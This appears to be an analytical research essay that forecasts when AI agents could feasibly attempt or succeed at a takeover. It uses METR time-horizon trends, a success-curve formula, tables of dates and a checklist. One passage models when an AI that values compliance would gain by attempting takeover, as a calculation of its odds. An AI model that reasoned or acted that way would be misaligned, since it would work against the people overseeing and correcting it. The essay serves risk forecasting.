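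How long a task takes also depends on how well the person doing it knows the surroundings. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, not the maintainers'. METR's horizon therefore measures work by someone new to the job. A forecaster who estimates the plan length T from how long a well-placed insider would need should multiply that time by a similar factor, unless the AI has spent long enough inside the organisation to know it as well as the insider does. A factor of 5 to 18 delays the forecast date by 9 to 17 months at the faster pace.

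Unclear goals are harder to express as a factor. An agent repairing software can test whether the repair works, but an AI trying to win over an official has no such test, and the official may be lying. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for information they hadn't been given. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

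Most mistakes in a software task are also reversible. The agent can delete a bad file and start again without lowering its final score. The models Kwa and colleagues studied got better at recovering from mistakes. In a sample of failed runs, GPT-4 got stuck repeating the same failed action in 12 of 31, but the later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. In a takeover, an AI can't unsend a threatening message or take back a bribe. Its measured success rate depends on many repairs that it couldn't make there, so its chance of success on a plan with many irreversible steps would be lower than we would predict from its horizon.

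Opponents are different because they can improve. The other gaps might stay roughly constant while AI advances, but people can strengthen their defences every year, partly by using AI. Suppose better defences double the horizon needed for a takeover every M months, while the best horizon doubles every D months. The gap then closes by one doubling every

1 / (1/D − 1/M)

months. If the required horizon starts at 167 hours and doubles once a year, the gap closes by one doubling every six months on the four-month trend, and the wait grows from 15 months to 23. On the seven-month trend, it grows from 27 months to 64. If the required horizon grew as fast as the AI's own, the date would never arrive.

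## The dates under each assumption, worked through

Once a forecaster has chosen a plan length, a required chance of success and a trend, one formula gives the date. On METR's log-logistic curve, an AI that needs odds of d × Q / (1 − Q) on a single attempt must have a 50% horizon of T × (d × Q / (1 − Q))^(1/β). Counting the doublings between the starting horizon, h₀, and that one gives

months from the starting date = D × [log₂(T / h₀) + log₂(d × Q / (1 − Q)) / β].

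The first term in the brackets is the number of doublings until an agent has even odds of completing the plan in one attempt. The second term adds doublings if the AI needs better than even odds, and subtracts them if it can manage with worse. What happens after a failure affects only the second term.

The examples below use the 167-hour plan, the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and a β of 0.8. They show how far each assumption moves a date, but they aren't forecasts of a takeover, because nobody knows whether a month of skilled work would be enough for one.

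### One date in full

Suppose a forecaster requires a 99% chance of eventual success, believes that one failure in ten would be final, and expects the horizon to double every four months.

1. A 99% chance means overall odds of 99 to one. Multiplying by d = 0.1 gives the odds needed on each attempt, 9.9 to one, which is a 91% chance.
2. The base-2 logarithm of 9.9 is 3.31. Dividing by 0.8 gives 4.13 doublings.
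3. The plan is 13.9 times as long as the starting horizon, which adds 3.80 doublings.
4. The total is 7.93 doublings. At four months each, they take 31.7 months, until late September 2028.

By then the best agents would have a 50% horizon of about 2,900 hours, or a year and a half of human work.

### The dates side by side

| Overall chance (Q) | Chance that a failure is final (d) | Chance needed per attempt (p) | 50% horizon needed | Date if D is 4 months | Date if D is 7 months |
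|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 167 hours | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 2,600 hours | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| 99% | 1 | 99% | 52,000 hours | February 2030 | February 2033 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 9% | 9 hours | Already past | Already past |
| 90% | 0.1 | 47% | 146 hours | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 91% | 2,900 hours | September 2028 | September 2030 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 1% | 32 minutes | Already past | Already past |
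| 90% | 0.01 | 8% | 8 hours | Already past | Already past |
| 99% | 0.01 | 50% | 165 hours | May 2027 | April 2028 |

A forecaster who requires 99% gets a date of February 2030 on the faster trend if every failure is final, but May 2027 if only one failure in a hundred is. On the slower trend, the same change of assumption moves the date almost five years earlier.

For a plan of 2,000 hours, every date moves 14 months later on the faster trend and 25 months later on the slower one.

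Recent evidence favours the faster trend. METR reported in January that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, or doubled every three and a half months. On 20 November METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

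OpenAI released Astra in September, seven months after Opus 4.6. By then, the four-month trend gives a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and the seven-month trend gives 24 hours. Faisal doesn't state the success rate, so the match with a working week is only suggestive. If Astra's 50% horizon was 40 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months from that point brings the three dates for fatal failure forward to April 2027, June 2028 and October 2029.

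### When the date has already passed

In three rows of the table, Opus 4.6 already had a long enough horizon when it was released in February 2026. This means that at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong, not that a takeover was feasible then.

On the log-logistic curve, an agent with a 12-hour horizon completes a 167-hour plan about 11% of the time. If only one failure in ten is final and attempts are independent, its chance of eventual success is 55%. METR had studied the companies' internal agents that same month and the next, and judged that the agents could not have made a rogue deployment highly robust, so it is hard to believe they could have taken over the world more than half the time. The absence of a takeover is much weaker evidence against the 55% figure, because perhaps no AI has tried.

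With d at 0.01 and a required chance of 50%, the AI needs a horizon of only 32 minutes. That is shorter than the 39 minutes Kwa and colleagues measured for o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. An AI with a 1% chance of success per attempt would make about fifty attempts on average before it won or lost for good, which would take more than four years at a month each.

Any of several assumptions might be wrong. The plan may take much longer than a month, humans may stop more failed attempts than the forecaster expects, or success on software tasks may be a poor predictor of success at taking power. The curve may also overstate the chance that agents succeed at plans far longer than their horizons. For a 50% overall chance with d at 0.1, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.7 gives July 2026 on the faster trend, and a constant hazard rate gives October 2026. Those dates have passed too, so changing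 the curve doesn't solve the problem.

A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by starting from a judgement about the past. If Opus 4.6 had a 5% chance of eventually succeeding, reaching 50% means multiplying the odds by 19, which takes log₂(19) / 0.8 = 5.3 doublings. The date is November 2027 on the faster trend and March 2029 on the slower one. If Opus 4.6 had a 1% chance, the dates are November 2028 and December 2030.

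This calculation doesn't use the plan length or d, because the starting chance already reflects both. A forecaster who gives Opus 4.6 a 5% chance and sets d at 0.1 is implicitly assuming a plan of about 8,500 hours, or four years of work. Someone who finds that too long must raise d or give up one of the other assumptions.

### What a tenfold change in d is worth

Each tenfold fall in d brings the date forward by log₂(10) / β doublings. With β at 0.8, that is 4.15 doublings, or about 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 29 months if it doubles every seven. The shift is the same for any plan length and any required chance of success.

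A tenfold rise in the overall odds pushes the date back by the same amount. The formula depends only on the product of d and those odds, so two rows of the table give May 2027 even though their forecasters disagree about how safe humanity would be by then. One requires a 50% chance and thinks every failure would be final, while the other requires 99% and thinks one in a hundred failures would be.

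This makes a date hard to interpret without a probability. Paul Christiano's reported window for potential takeover, roughly May to November 2027, came without one. With a month-long plan and a four-month doubling time, the start of that window is consistent with either forecaster's assumptions.

The rule also applies to an AI deciding whether to try. If the AI values compliance at a fraction C of a successful takeover, the single-attempt threshold given earlier, written as odds, is d × C / (1 − C). This is the odds formula for repeated attempts with C in place of Q, so the AI should act when its chance of eventual success exceeds C.

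The rows for a 90% chance therefore also give the dates when a fairly contented AI, with C at 0.9, would first gain by trying. On the faster trend, that date is September 2028 if every failure is final and April 2027 if one in ten is. This assumes that the AI knows its odds and has no reason to wait for better ones.

### Two changes to the calculation

The dates for low values of d depend on the attempts being independent. If the correlation between attempts is 0.5, a 90% overall chance with d at 0.1 requires a 72% chance per attempt instead of 47%. The odds per attempt rise from 0.9 to 2.6, which adds 1.9 doublings. This moves the date from April to December 2027 on the faster trend, and from March 2028 to April 2029 on the slower one.

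Correlation also makes the date less sensitive to d. On the faster trend, with a 90% required chance, cutting d from 1 to 0.1 brings the date forward by nine months instead of 17. Cutting d again to 0.01 brings it forward by only another seven months.

If every failure is final and the required overall chance is 90%, lowering β from 0.8 to 0.6 moves the date from September 2028 to February 2029 on the faster trend, and from August 2030 to May 2031 on the slower one. β hardly matters when the AI needs roughly even odds per attempt, as it does for a 90% overall chance with d at 0.1. In that case, the same change moves the date by less than two weeks on either trend.

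A lower β also makes assumptions about failure more important. Each tenfold fall in d then shifts the forecast date by 22 months on the faster trend and 39 months on the slower one.

### Which inputs move the date most

The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time under the four-month trend. The ranges come from the estimates in earlier sections. Where an input's effect depends on the other inputs, the calculation starts from the September 2028 date, which assumes that a 90% chance of success is required and that every failure is final.

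| Input | Range | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of success (Q) | 50% to 99% | 33 months |
| Doubling time (D) | 4 to 7 months | 23 months |
| Plan length (T) | 40 to 2,000 hours | 23 months |
| Shape of growth | Each doubling takes 10% less, or 10% more, time than the last | 21 months |
| Chance that a failure is final (d) | 76% to 5% | 20 months |
| Starting horizon (h₀) | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 14 months |
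| Steepness of the success curve (β) | 1.0 to 0.6 | 8 months |
| Correlation between attempts, with d at 0.1 | 0 to 0.5 | 8 months |

The required chance ranks first, but the forecaster chooses it and can remove the ambiguity by stating it. The next four inputs are unknown, and their effects are similar in size. Assumptions about failure therefore matter about as much as the plan length or the doubling time, although published forecasts discuss them far less. The exact order depends on the ranges, and a forecaster who can't rule out a d of 1% should rank d above the plan length.

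An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date more when many doublings remain. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, o1 has a 39-minute horizon and the doubling time is 218 days, which puts a one-month horizon 4.8 years away. A doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years, while halving o1's horizon would add only 0.6. Agents have since covered much of the distance to a one-month horizon. If failure is fatal, going from a four-month to a seven-month doubling time now delays the 50% date by 11 months and the 99% date by three years.

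The 12-hour starting horizon for Opus 4.6 is also slightly inconsistent with a β of 0.8, because it comes from a curve fitted to that model alone, while a β of 0.8 suits a curve with the same steepness for every agent. METR's March note implies that Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes when all agents share one steepness. Using that figure would make every date in the main table about two months later on the faster trend and about four months later on the slower one.

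The formula omits messiness, which may matter as much as some of the inputs it includes. Kwa and colleagues rated the messiness of their tasks on a 16-point scale. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, but they estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower.

On that rough relationship, an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at a task of average messiness would have about an 11% chance at one as messy as the messiest in the suite. Raising that chance back to 50% would take nearly four doublings, or 15 months on the faster trend. A takeover plan would presumably be even messier.

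METR's November results also suggest that agents lag on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The effect on dates depends on whether AI performance on messy work lags by a fixed factor or improves more slowly. Kwa and colleagues' results point to a fixed delay. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening for work inside AI companies. He writes that in OpenAI's internal data, the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

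Four months of one company's data can't establish a long-run trend. But if Naam is right, the error is in the doubling time, and the strictest forecasts are off by the most. If horizons on realistic work doubled only once a year (an invented figure) and failure were fatal, an AI would have a 50% chance of success in November 2029 and a 90% chance in November 2033.

### How faster growth shrinks the gaps

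All the gaps so far depend on a constant doubling time. If doubling times shrink, the extra doublings that a stricter forecaster requires take less time, because they come last. The next table assumes that every failure is final and that the first doubling takes four months.

| Each doubling takes | Q = 50% | Q = 90% | Q = 99% | Gap between 50% and 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | May 2027 | September 2028 | February 2030 | 33 months |
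| 10% less time than the last | March 2027 | December 2027 | June 2028 | 16 months |
| 10% more time than the last | July 2027 | September 2029 | April 2033 | 69 months |

Acceleration brings the 50% date forward by only two months but the 99% date by 20. It also reduces the effect of d. Cutting d from 1 to 0.1 shifts the 90% date by ten months and the 99% date by only six. On this path the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029, so every date comes before then, whatever happens after a failure.

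If growth slows, however, the date depends heavily on whether humans would permanently stop an AI whose takeover attempt failed, because each extra doubling takes longer than the one before.

Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial share of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon. If Astra's reported horizon of a week is right, horizons have reached that range. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates progress at Anthropic has doubled in pace, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

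METR made that estimate with a different capability measure, so it may not apply directly to horizons. If it did, and the doubling time fell from four months to two and stayed there, every gap in the main table would halve. Disagreements about failed attempts would then matter less for the date, but they would still matter for how well humans could respond, since the date would also come sooner.

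### Errors and their direction

Most of the mistakes that distort these dates push them in a predictable direction.

- Counting recovery twice makes the date too early. An AI with C at 0.9 will try at a 47% chance per attempt if one failure in ten is final, and that figure already includes its ability to survive failure. Treating 47% as the overall chance and applying d again lowers the requirement to 8%, which moves the date 17 months earlier on the faster trend. Raising an agent's measured success rate because it can repair its own mistakes is the same error.
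- Treating retries as independent also makes the date too early. The error grows as d falls. With a correlation of 0.5, it is eight months on the faster trend for a 90% chance with d at 0.1, and a year for a 99% chance with d at 0.01.
- Changing the plan length and the required chance together can push the date either way. Going from a month of work at 50% to a year at 90% adds 30 months on the faster trend, of which the longer plan accounts for only 14. If a forecaster lengthens the plan to cover holding on to power, then raises the required chance because holding on is difficult, the date is too late.
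- Reading a feasibility date as a prediction usually puts the takeover too early, since the AI may never try and its plan would take time to carry out.
- Trusting the low end of the curve probably makes the date too early, as the rows that have already passed suggest. At the high end, the error could go either way. A constant hazard rate brings the 99% date with fatal failure forward from February 2030 to May 2029, but if agents always fail at least 1% of the time, they never get there. METR also warns that a 99% horizon would be very sensitive to broken tasks, because a few faulty tests can look like an agent's own failures.
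- Forgetting that d affects the AI's decision makes the expected date of a first attempt too late. If a forecaster assumes that the contented AI will always wait for a 90% chance per attempt, the estimate is 17 months too late when only one failure in ten is final.

Some of these errors can cancel out. A forecaster who treats retries as independent but assumes too long a plan may reach a reasonable date by accident. But the date will still move by the wrong amount when either assumption changes.

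### A checklist for a published date

1. Does the date refer to when a takeover becomes feasible, when an AI tries, or when it succeeds? At what point does the plan count as complete?
2. Is the stated percentage the AI's chance of success or the forecaster's confidence in the date?
3. Does that chance cover one attempt or all of them? If all, what is the chance that a failure is final, and how many attempts would the AI need?
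4. Where does the plan length come from, and what success rate was it originally paired with?
5. What chance per attempt does the forecast require? Below 20% or above 80%, the date depends on parts of the success curve that researchers have barely tested.
6. Which model's horizon does the forecast start from, and does growth stay steady, speed up or slow down?
7. What chance of eventual success do the same assumptions give Opus 4.6 in February 2026? If the answer is implausibly high, at least one assumption needs to change.
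8. How far does the date move if the chance that a failure is final is ten times lower, and does it still move that far if the AI's attempts tend to fail for the same reason?
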